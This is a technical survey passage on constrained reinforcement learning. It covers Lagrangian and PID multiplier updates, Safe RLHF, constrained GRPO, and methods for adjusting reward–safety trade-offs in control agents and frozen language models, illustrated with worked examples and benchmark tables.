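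They trace this to a general property of two-player problems, which appears even in the simple case where one player picks x to minimise xy and the other picks y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0. With simultaneous gradient steps of size η, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx, so each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². The players circle the solution and move slowly away from it.

Their method, ReLOAD, replaces each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For the multiplier this gives:

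λ ← max(0, λ + η(2J_C − J_C,prev − d))

If the limit is 25 and the cost has fallen from 60 to 40, the plain rule still raises λ by 15η. The new rule lowers it by 5η because it extrapolates the fall in cost to 20. Researchers call such updates optimistic. The policy's updates must be optimistic too, since Moskovitz and colleagues prove that in some problems the policy and λ never settle if only one of them updates optimistically. For the policy, the algorithm keeps a copy of the previous critic and evaluates both critics on the same data. In the walker task, ReLOAD produced an agent that walked forward on its knees, within the height limit. The convergence proof covers the version that works directly with state and action frequencies, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a theory for the version with neural networks.

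Ding and colleagues give guarantees for methods that update the policy itself. Their regularised method adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, with strength τ, and a term τλ²/2 that discourages large multipliers. The bonus breaks the tie at λ = 1. In the three-action problem with τ = 0.1, the method would settle at a multiplier of about 0.996, where the best policy plays fast about 61% of the time. Its cost is then about 6.1, slightly over the limit, because the τλ²/2 term keeps the multiplier too low. A developer can correct for this by training with a slightly stricter limit. The guaranteed convergence is slow, taking on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the last policy within ε of the best return and of the limit.

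Their second method uses optimistic updates for both players and converges much faster, with its error shrinking by at least a constant factor per update. It requires that all optimal policies visit each state equally often and that every state has some chance of being the starting state. In their test, the last policy from a standard method broke the constraint, while both new methods met it.

### Overshoot and the PID multiplier

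A neural network policy takes time to respond to a change in λ, which adds to the oscillation. The standard rule sets λ to a running total of past violations, so λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit. The penalty is therefore strongest just as the cost gets back down to the limit, and the cost continues to fall well below it. λ must shrink before the agent returns to earning reward, and by then it may have shrunk too far.

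Engineers see the same pattern in thermostats and other controllers that respond only to accumulated error, a method called integral control. Stooke and colleagues found that the multiplier λ trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle in their runs, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. Raising the learning rate made the swings in cost smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but it also lowered the return, because λ jumped between extremes and the agent could not learn steadily from reward.

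Their remedy was proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds two terms to the running total. At each update, the algorithm computes:

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, J_C − J_C,prev)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

The integral term K_I I is the old rule, and is still needed because only an accumulated total can keep λ positive once the cost has settled at the limit. The proportional term K_P Δ responds to the current violation and disappears as soon as the violation does. The derivative term K_D D raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even below the limit. It is zero when the cost falls, so it never slows an improvement.

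Suppose the limit is 25, K_I = 0.01 and K_P = K_D = 0.02. The cost has just risen from 40 to 50, and the running total is 100. Then λ = 0.5 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.7. If the cost falls to 20 at the next update, the total drops to 95 and λ = −0.1 + 0.95 + 0 = 0.85, half its previous value. With integral control alone, λ would have fallen only from 1 to 0.95.

In 2020 this method set a new state of the art on Safety Gym. On one of the harder tasks, in which a four-legged robot presses buttons, the proportional term damped the swings at all four cost limits that Stooke and colleagues tried. It also made the results less sensitive to the choice of K_I across the tasks they studied. The derivative term removed the overshoot. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of the new terms to later work.

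Apart from the cut-off at zero, ReLOAD's optimistic multiplier update is the same as PID control with K_P = K_I = η and no derivative term. The result of Moskovitz and colleagues on a single optimistic player therefore implies that PID control with these gains can keep cycling if the policy learns in the ordinary way. The result doesn't rule out that a stronger proportional term could stop the cycling, and in the button task K_P was 100 times K_I. Damping the oscillations doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the test by Ding and colleagues, a PID multiplier hardly oscillated and met the constraint, but its return was far below the best.

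The optimal λ also depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the optimal λ becomes ten times larger, and a controller with the old settings approaches it too slowly. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, after which multiplying or dividing the rewards by ten hardly changed training.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2023. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies their algorithm as PPO-Lagrangian. The two learned scoring models supply the reward and cost signals, and an episode is one answer to one prompt.

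The limit only makes sense if the cost model has a meaningful zero. Rankings cannot provide one, since they determine only the differences between scores. Dai and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers to label each answer as safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Training on these labels put the zero between harmful and harmless answers. In the objective, they require the average cost plus a constant to be at most zero, so a larger constant makes the limit stricter. Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero.

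*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the procedure to models that also take images, spells out a similar multiplier update:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C

Here α is a learning rate and J_C is a moving average of the cost model's scores. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive without a cut-off. With α = 0.1 and J_C = 2, a λ of 1 rises by about 22% in one update, but a λ of 0.01 rises by only 0.2%. If λ has fallen close to zero during a long stretch of safe answers, it will therefore rise slowly when harmful answers return.

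Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. In each round, they collected new answers and human labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran Lagrangian training again. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training set. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful than Alpaca-7B.

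### Constrained GRPO

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. The model draws a group of answers to the same prompt, and an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds learned multipliers to GRPO. Each cost is 1 if an answer or trajectory breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the limit on a cost is the share of answers or trajectories allowed to break that rule. The weights on reward and costs always add up to 1.

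The obvious approach is to combine reward and costs into one score and then normalise it. The alternative is to normalise each signal separately and then combine the advantages. Girgis and colleagues show that the first approach effectively weights each normalised signal by its multiplier times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the combined score.

Suppose one answer in a group of 16 breaks a rule, and reward and cost each have a weight of 0.5. The cost then has a standard deviation of 0.24. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the cost, the effective weights are 0.97 on reward and 0.24 on cost. If the answers later become similar in quality and the reward's standard deviation falls to 0.1, the effective weights become 0.38 and 0.92, so the cost now has more influence than the reward even though both weights are still set to 0.5.

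Within a single group, dividing the combined score by one number preserves the original ratio of reward to cost, but normalising each signal separately does not. Girgis and colleagues accept that their approach no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, and defend it by pointing to how training behaves. In a small grid world with lava tiles and a battery, they allowed a violation rate of 1% for each hazard. Combining rewards kept both rates close to zero from early on, even though the multipliers were small. When they combined advantages, the rates rose towards the limit and training was more consistent across five seeds.

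They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes. The rules were to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each with a target of 99% compliance. For comparison, they used two sets of fixed weights. The first gave 0.25 to each rule and 0.25 to the remaining driving objectives. The second, tuned to the model's initial weaknesses, gave 0.1 to collisions, 0.8 to the drivable area, 0.05 to direction and 0.05 to the remaining objectives. The table gives the overall driving score, from 0 to 1, in real scenes and in synthetic scenes where the car must correct its course.

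| Weights | Real scenes, rewards combined | Real scenes, advantages combined | Synthetic scenes, rewards combined | Synthetic scenes, advantages combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal | 0.445 | 0.490 | 0.347 | 0.370 |
| Fixed, tuned | 0.463 | 0.623 | 0.350 | 0.385 |
| Learned multipliers | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.436 | 0.516 |

Combining advantages scored higher in every row. The model scored 0.651 and 0.444 before this training, so training with any of the fixed weights made it worse. Learned multipliers still did not meet the targets on the test scenes. With advantages combined, the car stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of real scenes and avoided at-fault collisions in 95.7%. PPO-Lagrangian, which does train a critic, scored 0.737 and 0.536, so it did better than combining advantages in the synthetic scenes.

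Results were similar on school mathematics problems, where the reward favored short answers and correctness was one of the constraints. Combining advantages raised the share of correct answers from 64.0% to 71.2% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 73.1% to 88.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model, although the larger model's answers became about twice as long. *SafeDojo* (2026) has since applied the same separate normalisation to a robot arm that learns from imagined video, using one multiplier and one limit of 0.2 on predicted contact risk.

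### One run, one limit

A standard Lagrangian run produces one policy for the one limit the developer chose beforehand. Stooke and colleagues had to train their robot separately at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 to show how it behaved at each. The multiplier passes through many values during a run, but the intermediate policies are only partly trained for those values, so saved copies of them do not form a trade-off frontier.

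If training has converged, the final multiplier estimates how much return would increase if the limit allowed one more unit of cost. It does not provide the policy for that looser limit. Training afresh with the weight fixed at that value may not even reproduce the policy for the old limit, and assuming that it will is the scalarization fallacy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists later variants of Safe RLHF, including one that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. These variants also change the model's parameters, so an operator who later wants a stricter language model has to train it again.

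## How can a control agent's balance be changed without retraining?

A developer can change a control agent's balance between reward and safety cost while all its network parameters stay frozen, but has to prepare for this during training. There are four main ways to do so. The agent can take the weight between reward and cost as an input, combine separate reward and cost critics at each step, push a randomly generated plan towards reward and away from cost, or take the cost limit as an input.

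### A policy that takes the weight as an input

At the start of each training episode, the developer draws a weight λ at random from a range, say 0 to 10, and feeds it to the network along with the state. The agent then trains on reward minus λ times cost. If the log stores reward and cost separately, some algorithms can also rescore old experience under other weights. After training, the operator can change the balance by entering a different λ. Liao and colleagues' drone controller worked this way with its network frozen, but it tracked energy budgets less closely than policies each trained for a single budget.

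One reason for such errors is that a single network has to represent the best policy for every weight, and the best policy can change abruptly. In the three-action problem, it jumps from fast to safe at λ = 1. Neural networks tend to smooth out such jumps. This does little harm when the network outputs action probabilities, because a blend of fast and safe is still on the trade-off frontier. But it can be dangerous with continuous actions. If the best route passes to the left of a hazard zone at low weights and to the right at high weights, a network that outputs an average steering angle at medium weights will drive through the zone. A developer can look for such faults by running the policy at increasing weights and checking whether its safety cost ever goes up.

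Li, Mustafa and colleagues add in *TORA* (2026) that these policies can overfit to the weights they saw in training and must be retrained for a new objective, such as a second kind of cost.

A developer may have only a few policies, each trained at one weight. In *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) infer the policies for weights in between. One of their motivating examples is a cancer treatment policy that balances shrinking the tumour against limiting damage to the immune system. The right weight differs between patients.

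Suppose the developer has policies for λ = 1 and λ = 5 and wants one for λ = 3. In any state, each trained policy has its own distribution over actions. The method treats the weight like time and works out how actions would move from one distribution to the other. It learns a measure of effort under which moving through regions where the trained policies often act takes less effort. It then pairs each action from the λ = 1 policy with one from the λ = 5 policy, keeping the total effort low, and fits a curved path between them. To act at λ = 3, the agent samples an action from the λ = 1 policy and moves it halfway along its path.

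Amad and van der Schaar report that this reproduces networks' outputs at untried settings better than the alternatives they tested. The preference for well-populated regions should make the robot less likely to steer into the hazard zone, but it can't rule this out. If the best policy jumps from left to right somewhere between the two weights, a continuous path has to cross the gap, and we can't tell from the two trained policies where the jump occurs. Even if the actions match closely, the cost may not, since small steering errors can add up over a long delivery.

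### Combining a reward critic and a cost critic

A developer can also train one policy, learn a reward critic Q_R and a cost critic Q_C for it, and leave the balance until the agent acts. In each state s, the agent takes the action a with the largest value of:

Q_R(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a)

Changing λ requires no further learning, and an agent could adjust it during execution. But this rule generally doesn't give the best policy for λ, because the critics predict what happens if the agent returns to the policy they were trained on after the current action. An example with two decisions shows the problem. The delivery robot first chooses between the road and the yard. If it chooses the yard, it then either cuts through the hazard zones or skirts them.

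| Route | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Yard, then cut through | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Yard, then skirt | 8 | 1 | 7 |

Suppose the critics come from a policy trained on reward alone, which always cuts through the zones. At λ = 1, they score the yard at 10 − 10 = 0 and the road at 5, so the robot takes the road. The best route at this weight is to enter the yard and skirt the zones, which scores 7. The robot would have taken that route if it had entered the yard, because at the second decision the critics correctly score skirting at 7 and cutting through at 0. It doesn't enter because the yard's score at the first decision is based on the original policy, which cuts through.

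The error can also lead the critics to underestimate cost. If they were trained on a policy that always skirts the zones, they predict a cost of 1 for entering the yard. At λ = 0.1 the robot enters. Cutting through then scores 9 and skirting scores 7.9, so the robot cuts through and incurs a cost of 10 instead of the predicted 1.

### Choosing from a library of policies

The robot took the road because its critics described only one way of continuing. An agent with a library of policies, each with its own two critics, can compare several. At each step it scores every action under every policy i in the library and takes the action with the highest score:

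max over a and i of [Q_R^i(s, a) − λQ_C^i(s, a)]

Researchers call this generalised policy improvement. Suppose the library contains one policy that cuts through the yard and another that skirts the zones. At λ = 1, entering the yard now scores 7 because the robot can use the second policy's critics. The robot enters the yard, skirts the zones and gets the best available score.

With exact critics, the resulting policy's weighted score is at least as high as that of every library policy, from every starting state. Suppose M(s, a) is the highest weighted score available from taking action a in state s and then following one library policy, and policy i achieves it. This score is the immediate reward minus λ times the immediate cost, plus the discounted score of continuing with policy i. At the next state, the agent takes the action with the highest M. That M is at least policy i's score there,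 so switching to this action and the library policy that achieves its M never lowers the total. Repeating the switch at every later step shows that the agent's true score is at least M(s, a). If the critics' weighted scores are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε at γ = 0.99.

The guarantee covers only the weighted score, so the cost can still exceed the limit. Suppose a delivery has two legs. On each leg the robot can hurry, for a reward of 6 and a cost of 4, or go slowly, for no reward and no cost. One library policy hurries only on the first leg and another only on the second. Both have a cost of 4, within a limit of 5, and both score 2 at λ = 1. The combined agent hurries on both legs, because each time adds 2 to the score. Its score rises to 4, consistent with the guarantee, but its cost rises to 8. It does the same at any weight below 1.5, and above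 1.5 it goes slowly on both legs and earns no reward. The library contains two policies that earn a reward of 6 within the limit, but the agent could behave like one of them only at a weight of exactly 1.5.

If S is the best weighted score in the library, the theorem implies that the new policy's cost is at most (J_R − S)/λ. In this example the bound is (12 − 2)/1 = 10, which is twice the limit. The bound is useful only when the weight λ is large.

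### Guiding a diffusion planner

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. In control, the result is an action or a plan, which is a sequence of future states and sometimes actions. At each step, the network estimates which direction would make the noisy plan more like the plans in the training data. This direction is the gradient of the plan's log probability, known as the score function. Guidance adds other directions to the score, and the operator sets their strengths.

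Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, give a simple case with one adjustable strength, w. They train a network on logged actions and label an action as good if a critic estimates that it does at least as well as the policy's average. They hide the label 10% of the time, so the network learns to work with and without it. When the agent acts, it computes both directions and moves along:

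unlabelled + w × (labelled − unlabelled)

At w = 0 the agent imitates all the data, and at w = 1 it imitates the good actions. Larger values make it favor actions that are more likely to be good even more strongly. In theory, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to its frequency in the data times p(good)^w, where p(good) is the probability that the action is good. If two actions are equally common and have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 of being good, the agent takes the better one 80% of the time at w = 1 and 94% of the time at w = 2.

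The theory fits the paper's experiments only loosely. The label marks each action in a given state as either good or not, so p(good) is 0 or 1 and raising w above zero should change nothing. In the experiments, raising w still improved performance, up to a point where the policy broke down. Here w balances reward against staying close to the data and doesn't involve safety cost, but the experiments show how an operator can sweep a weight over a single trained network.

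TORA, the method of Li, Mustafa and colleagues, lets an operator change the balance between reward and safety cost without retraining. They train a diffusion planner on the whole data set, then fine-tune one copy for reward and another for low cost, using pairs of plan segments labelled by which one did better on the copy's objective. A KL penalty of strength β keeps both copies close to the original planner. At inference, the operator chooses weights w_R and w_C that add up to 1, and the agent combines the two copies' noise estimates in those proportions. A separate network then computes the action needed to reach the planned next state.

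Behind this is a neat identity. With a KL penalty, the best planner for reward R gives each plan a probability proportional to p_ref × exp(R/β), where p_ref is its probability under the original planner. The best planner for low cost C uses exp(−C/β) instead. Raising the two distributions to the powers w_R and w_C and multiplying them gives:

p_ref × exp((w_R R − w_C C)/β)

This is the best planner for the weighted objective. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, so the score functions add too.

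The identity holds for finished plans, but the networks work on noisy ones. Noise mixes the probabilities of neighbouring plans, and multiplying two distributions after mixing generally gives a different result from multiplying them first, so the summed directions are only approximately right. The labels also record which segment had the lower cost but not by how much, so the weights don't correspond to a fixed exchange rate between reward and cost.

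Li, Mustafa and colleagues tested a weight sweep on six simulated tasks in which balls, cars and drones run or circle. For each task, they tried evenly spaced weights and kept the one that earned the most reward within the cost limit. At the chosen weights, the average cost over three seeds ranged from 0.00 to 0.94 times the limit, though BallRun, at 0.92 ± 0.22, was close enough that some seeds may have exceeded it. Because the researchers measured cost before choosing the weight, these results show that a suitable weight existed for each task, but not that an operator could have picked it in advance.

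Some of the chosen settings used almost none of the allowed cost. DroneRun had a cost of 0.00 and a reward of 0.27, and CarRun had a cost of 0.01. On the harder circling tasks, a competing method that trains a new policy on generated data earned much more reward while staying within the limit (0.76 against 0.42 for the car, and 0.60 against 0.16 for the drone). On tasks that trade speed against energy, TORA did about as well as a diffusion planner that takes the weights as inputs during training, and slightly worse with a four-legged robot.

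Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reward and cost need different kinds of guidance because reward ranks plans, while a cost limit rules some out. Their planner, SDGD, is trained on logged plans together with cost limits. When it acts, it computes one direction for adjusting the plan given the requested limit and another without a limit, then amplifies the difference between them by a strength w. It also adds the gradient of a learned reward predictor, scaled by a separate strength.

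They avoid gradients of predicted cost because their cost predictors correlated only weakly and unreliably with the true cost when applied to noisy plans. To test this choice, they swapped the two methods, using gradients to guide cost and conditioning to guide reward. The swapped version exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks they show, with costs from 1.11 to 9.38 times the limit, compared with 0.03 to 0.63 times the limit for the original.

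Reward guidance can still make a plan less safe when high reward and high cost occur together in the data. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a large penalty from the reward target of any plan that incurs cost in its first few steps, which the robot executes before planning again. Without this penalty, strong reward guidance pushed the cost over the limit. Extending the penalty to more steps makes the agent more cautious.

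They also varied both strengths on a driving benchmark. Each cell below gives the reward, then the cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Reward guidance | Strength on the limit w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 | w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.39, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.13 | 0.41, 0.11 | 0.41, 0.11 |
| Second | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.42, 0.36 | 0.43, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.16 |
| Third | 0.49, 0.78 | 0.44, 0.59 | 0.42, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.18 |
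| Strongest | 0.51, 1.84 | 0.46, 0.87 | 0.45, 0.52 | 0.31, 0.21 |

Fifteen of the 16 settings met the limit, so the strengths don't need precise tuning here. But at w = 8, going from the second to the strongest reward guidance lowered the reward from 0.43 to 0.31 and raised the cost. An operator who assumes that stronger guidance always increases reward could end up well below the trade-off frontier.

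### Entering a cost limit instead of a weight

SDGD takes the cost limit as an input, so the operator doesn't have to search for a weight. Several other offline methods, which train only on logged data, do the same. A constrained decision transformer (CDT) is a sequence model trained on logged episodes, with each step labelled by the reward and cost still to come. The operator enters a target reward and a cost limit, and the agent continues the sequence as if it will meet both. Some pairs of targets can't be met together, and the model has no reliable way to choose which one to meet. Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) trains several policies with different balances and, at each state, uses the most rewarding one whose predicted cost is within the limit. The constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC) feeds the limit to both the policy and its critics.

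In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) propose budget-conditioned reachability, which avoids the stale cost critic of the two-decision example. They first ignore reward and learn Q_C*(s, a), the lowest future cost attainable after taking action a in state s. With a remaining budget δ, the agent may take an action only if Q_C*(s, a) ≤ δ. They then train the policy to maximise reward on logged steps paired with many budgets, so the operator can choose any budget later.

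In the yard example with a limit of 5, the robot is allowed to enter because the most careful route from there costs only 1. Once inside, it can't cut through, which would cost 10, so it skirts the zones for a reward of 8. In the three-action problem with a limit of 6, the rule excludes fast, so the agent takes middle, which no weight would have selected. The 60% mixture earns more reward, but the rule excludes it too because it sometimes takes fast, whose own expected cost exceeds the limit.

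If the agent's actions always have the same result, the budget update is simple. The agent subtracts the cost it has just incurred and divides by the discount factor γ. Chance complicates this. Suppose there is no discounting, the budget is 5, and an action costs nothing itself but leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest attainable cost is 0 or to one where it is 8. The lowest expected cost is 4, so the action is allowed. But if the agent reaches the bad state with a budget of 5, no action there is allowed. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use:

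new budget = V_C*(s′) + (δ − Q_C*(s, a))/γ

Here V_C*(s′) is the lowest attainable cost from the next state. In the example, the new budget is 1 in the good state and 9 in the bad one, which averages 5. They prove that any policy that follows the rule meets the limit in expectation, provided the limit is attainable and the cost estimates are exact. A single episode can still exceed the limit. The rule also excludes some feasible policies when outcomes are random, although this lowered the return only slightly in their small grid worlds. In larger tasks the agent has to learn the cost estimates, and it follows the rule only because offline training keeps it close to the permitted examples.

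### How often did agents keep the requested limit?

DSRL, a standard offline benchmark, has 38 tasks with simulated robots and cars. Brahmanage and Kumar ran each method with three seeds at each of three cost limits. The table shows cost as a multiple of the limit, the spread of that cost over these runs, and the average reward.

| Method | Safety Gym (21 tasks) | Bullet (8 tasks) | Driving (9 tasks) |
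|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1.06 ± 0.59, reward 0.54 | 1.04 ± 1.65, reward 0.68 | 0.80 ± 0.61, reward 0.42 |
| CAPS | 0.76 ± 1.43, reward 0.36 | 0.86 ± 1.82, reward 0.57 | 0.54 ± 0.69, reward 0.38 |
| CCAC | 3.18 ± 5.24, reward 0.41 | 1.07 ± 2.04, reward 0.54 | 0.07 ± 0.06, reward −0.06 |
| Budget-conditioned reachability | 0.57 ± 0.68, reward 0.38 | 0.67 ± 0.46, reward 0.58 | 0.81 ± 0.27, reward 0.69 |

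Budget-conditioned reachability had an average cost within the limit of 1 on all 38 tasks, but individual results may have exceeded it. On one task, in which a robot presses buttons, its cost was 0.79 ± 2.10. If the ± figure is a standard deviation, some of those results were over the limit, because costs that all lie between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5.

The methods also fail in different ways. On one navigation task, CDT's cost was 1.34 ± 0.05, so it exceeded the limit by about a third nearly every time. An operator could correct for that by setting a lower limit. On a button-pressing task, CAPS's cost averaged 0.96 ± 2.35, and no simple change to the limit would fix such a wide spread. CCAC kept its cost very low on the driving tasks, but its reward there was negative.

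Chen and colleagues used the same 38 tasks with a stricter cost limit of 10 units per episode; the usual protocol uses limits of up to 80 on some tasks. SDGD met the 10-unit limit on 36 tasks, CAPS on 21, CCAC on 20 and CDT on 16. These counts are based on averages over three seeds with no spread reported, and in seven of SDGD's 36 successes the cost was at least 90% of the limit. Because the limits differ, these results can't be used to rank SDGD against budget-conditioned reachability. SDGD is also slow, making about two decisions per second on a workstation graphics card.

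Brahmanage and Kumar also tested ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, using about two years of recorded traffic. The agent incurs a safety cost for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. Human captains came that close in 30% of cases, the budget-conditioned agent in 26% and CCAC in 11%. But CCAC never reached its destination, while the budget-conditioned agent got there 88% of the time. The other ships replayed their recorded routes and could not react to the agent, so the results provide little evidence of how real crews would respond.

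### Keeping to a budget on an unfamiliar task

All these agents work on the tasks they trained for. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) train an agent called SCARED to learn a new task from its own recent history while its parameters stay fixed. The network receives earlier states, actions, rewards and costs, along with the cost budget for the episode. In one test, the agent has to find a hidden goal on a 9-by-9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles. Goals and obstacles cluster near the centre in training and near the edges in testing.

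Its training uses a multiplier but charges only for cost above the limit. For a single episode, the objective is:

J_R − λ × max(0, J_C − d)

This lets a fixed weight make a mixture the only optimal policy, which no weight on the whole cost could do. In the three-action problem with d = 6 and λ = 2, always playing fast scores 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, middle scores 4 and the 60% mixture scores 6, the highest of any policy. Every weight above 1 makes the same mixture optimal. Moeini and colleagues prove that, in general, any multiplier above the largest optimal one works if the agent can solve the penalised problem exactly. That problem is harder than an ordinary one because the penalty depends on the policy's expected total cost and doesn't split into a separate penalty for each step.

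In tests with 100 budgets per environment, SCARED's return rose with the budget, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. A comparison agent that imitated the learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian needed a target reward as well as a budget. In the grid world, the comparison agent's return tended to fall as the budget grew.

A frozen policy that is given the budget can still choose an action that is likely to exceed it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a shield that checks each candidate action. Several cost critics estimate the candidate's future cost, and the shield uses the highest estimate. If this exceeds the remaining budget by x, the shield multiplies the candidate's weight by e^(−x). If two candidates start with equal weights, and one is within budget while the other is 3 units over, the agent picks the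 one over budget about 5% of the time.

When the actions are continuous, the shield can only choose among candidates proposed by the frozen policy. If 19 of 20 equally weighted candidates are 3 units over budget, the agent still picks one of them almost half the time. A stricter version removes every candidate over budget, but a small critic error can then exclude a good action. Kwon and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly in most environments. After a short period of experience, the shield gave a higher return than SCARED on four of five benchmarks, with the same or lower average cost on all five. It met most of the budgets tested, and most violations came at budgets close to zero.

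## How is the weight set when steering a frozen language model?

A frozen language model can write twenty complete answers before the user sees any of them, so a developer can change the balance between reward and safety cost by choosing which answer to show. In most methods, the developer picks the weight by hand. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, instead computes the weight from a cost limit.

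### Four places where a weight can enter

Parameter averaging starts from two copies of a model, one trained for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The developer picks weights w_R and w_C that add up to 1 and builds a new model with parameters w_R θ_R + w_C θ_C. This takes no further training, and the result runs as fast as a single model. The best-known version is Rewarded Soups.

The average can miss the best compromise, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, show with a model that has only two parameters, x and y. The two objectives are:

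r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²  and  r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so their equal-weight average is (2, 0), where the mean of the two objectives is −3.5. The best point is (2, −0.6), where the mean is −2.6. Because r₂ falls four times as steeply as r₁ in the y direction, the compromise should be closer to the second specialist, but averaging puts it halfway. Xie and colleagues therefore train each copy on a 60/40 blend of the objectives instead of one alone. Averaging these copies gives about (2, −0.58), which is almost optimal.

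Probability mixing keeps the specialised copies separate and combines their outputs for every token (a word or part of a word). Multi-objective decoding (MOD) takes a weighted sum of the copies' raw scores for each possible next token. The weight acts directly on the output, but the developer has to run every copy for each token generated.

Token-by-token guidance needs only the base language model and a way to score unfinished answers. It multiplies each candidate token's probability by exp(w × score), where w is the guidance strength. At w = 2, if two tokens start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, that token becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other.

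Best-of-N is the simplest method. The base model writes N complete answers, a reward model and a cost model score them, and the system returns the answer with the highest r − λc. In guidance and best-of-N, λ can be an exchange rate between reward and cost, as it was for the delivery robot, while the weights in averaging and mixing only set how much of each specialist to use.

### What happens when developers vary the weights

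Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, compared parameter averaging with retraining on Mistral-7B. On one set of test prompts, the model specialized for helpfulness scored 9.52 for helpfulness and −11.77 for harmlessness. The model specialized for harmlessness scored −7.21 for helpfulness and 13.05 for harmlessness, and refused most prompts. They averaged the two models' parameters with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and also trained a new model at each weight.

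They retrained in two ways. One maximised a weighted sum of the scores, and the other, P-GAPO, scaled the two gradients to the same length before weighting them. Both retrained frontiers lay entirely above the averaged one. P-GAPO mostly did better at the middle weights, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. The same reward and cost models scored the outputs in both training and testing, so part of retraining's advantage may come from exploiting errors in those models. Retraining also took one run per weight, whereas averaging needs only two specialists for any number of weights.

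In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) compared methods that leave the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, frozen. Their own method draws seven candidates for each next step of an answer. Three small add-on networks score the candidates for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons helps pick one. They tried seven sets of weights on 120 prompts, and another language model judged the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmonic mean in the table is low if any of the three scores is low. The last column shows how much this mean changed across the seven sets of weights.

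| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Harmonic mean | Range across weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 | 0.028 |
| Base model alone | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.030 |
| Best-of-N | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.022 |
| Parameter averaging | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 | 0.220 |
| Token guidance (ARGS) | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 | 0.035 |
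| Probability mixing (MOD) | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 | 0.048 |

Swiss-Knife had the best average, but it is hard to see any steering in these results. The base model does not use the weights, so its range of 0.030 is noise, and the ranges for Swiss-Knife and best-of-N are no larger. A harmonic mean can hide a trade-off between quality and safety, but Swiss-Knife's separate scores also barely changed. Its safety score was 0.955 with all the weight on helpfulness and 0.973 with all the weight on harmlessness. Swiss-Knife's honesty score was lowest when all the weight was on honesty.

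Only parameter averaging clearly responded to the weights. With all the weight on harmlessness, its safety rose to 0.998 and its quality fell to 0.408. MOD got its high safety score by refusing two thirds of the prompts. The base model already scored 0.975 for safety, so these prompts left little room for improvement and are a weak test of a safety weight.

Karmakar and colleagues also found that weights do not have their stated effect unless the developer first puts the scores on a common scale. Their harmlessness scores varied about six times as much among the candidates as their honesty scores, so with equal weights honesty had about 9% of the influence. Without rescaling, the harmonic mean fell by 0.217 in a paired test on half the prompts. Girgis and colleagues had the same problem in training.

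Rescaling has two drawbacks when the aim is to meet a cost limit. If all seven candidates are nearly harmless, rescaling enlarges the trivial differences between them until they count as much as serious ones would. It also removes the fixed zero and units that a limit requires.

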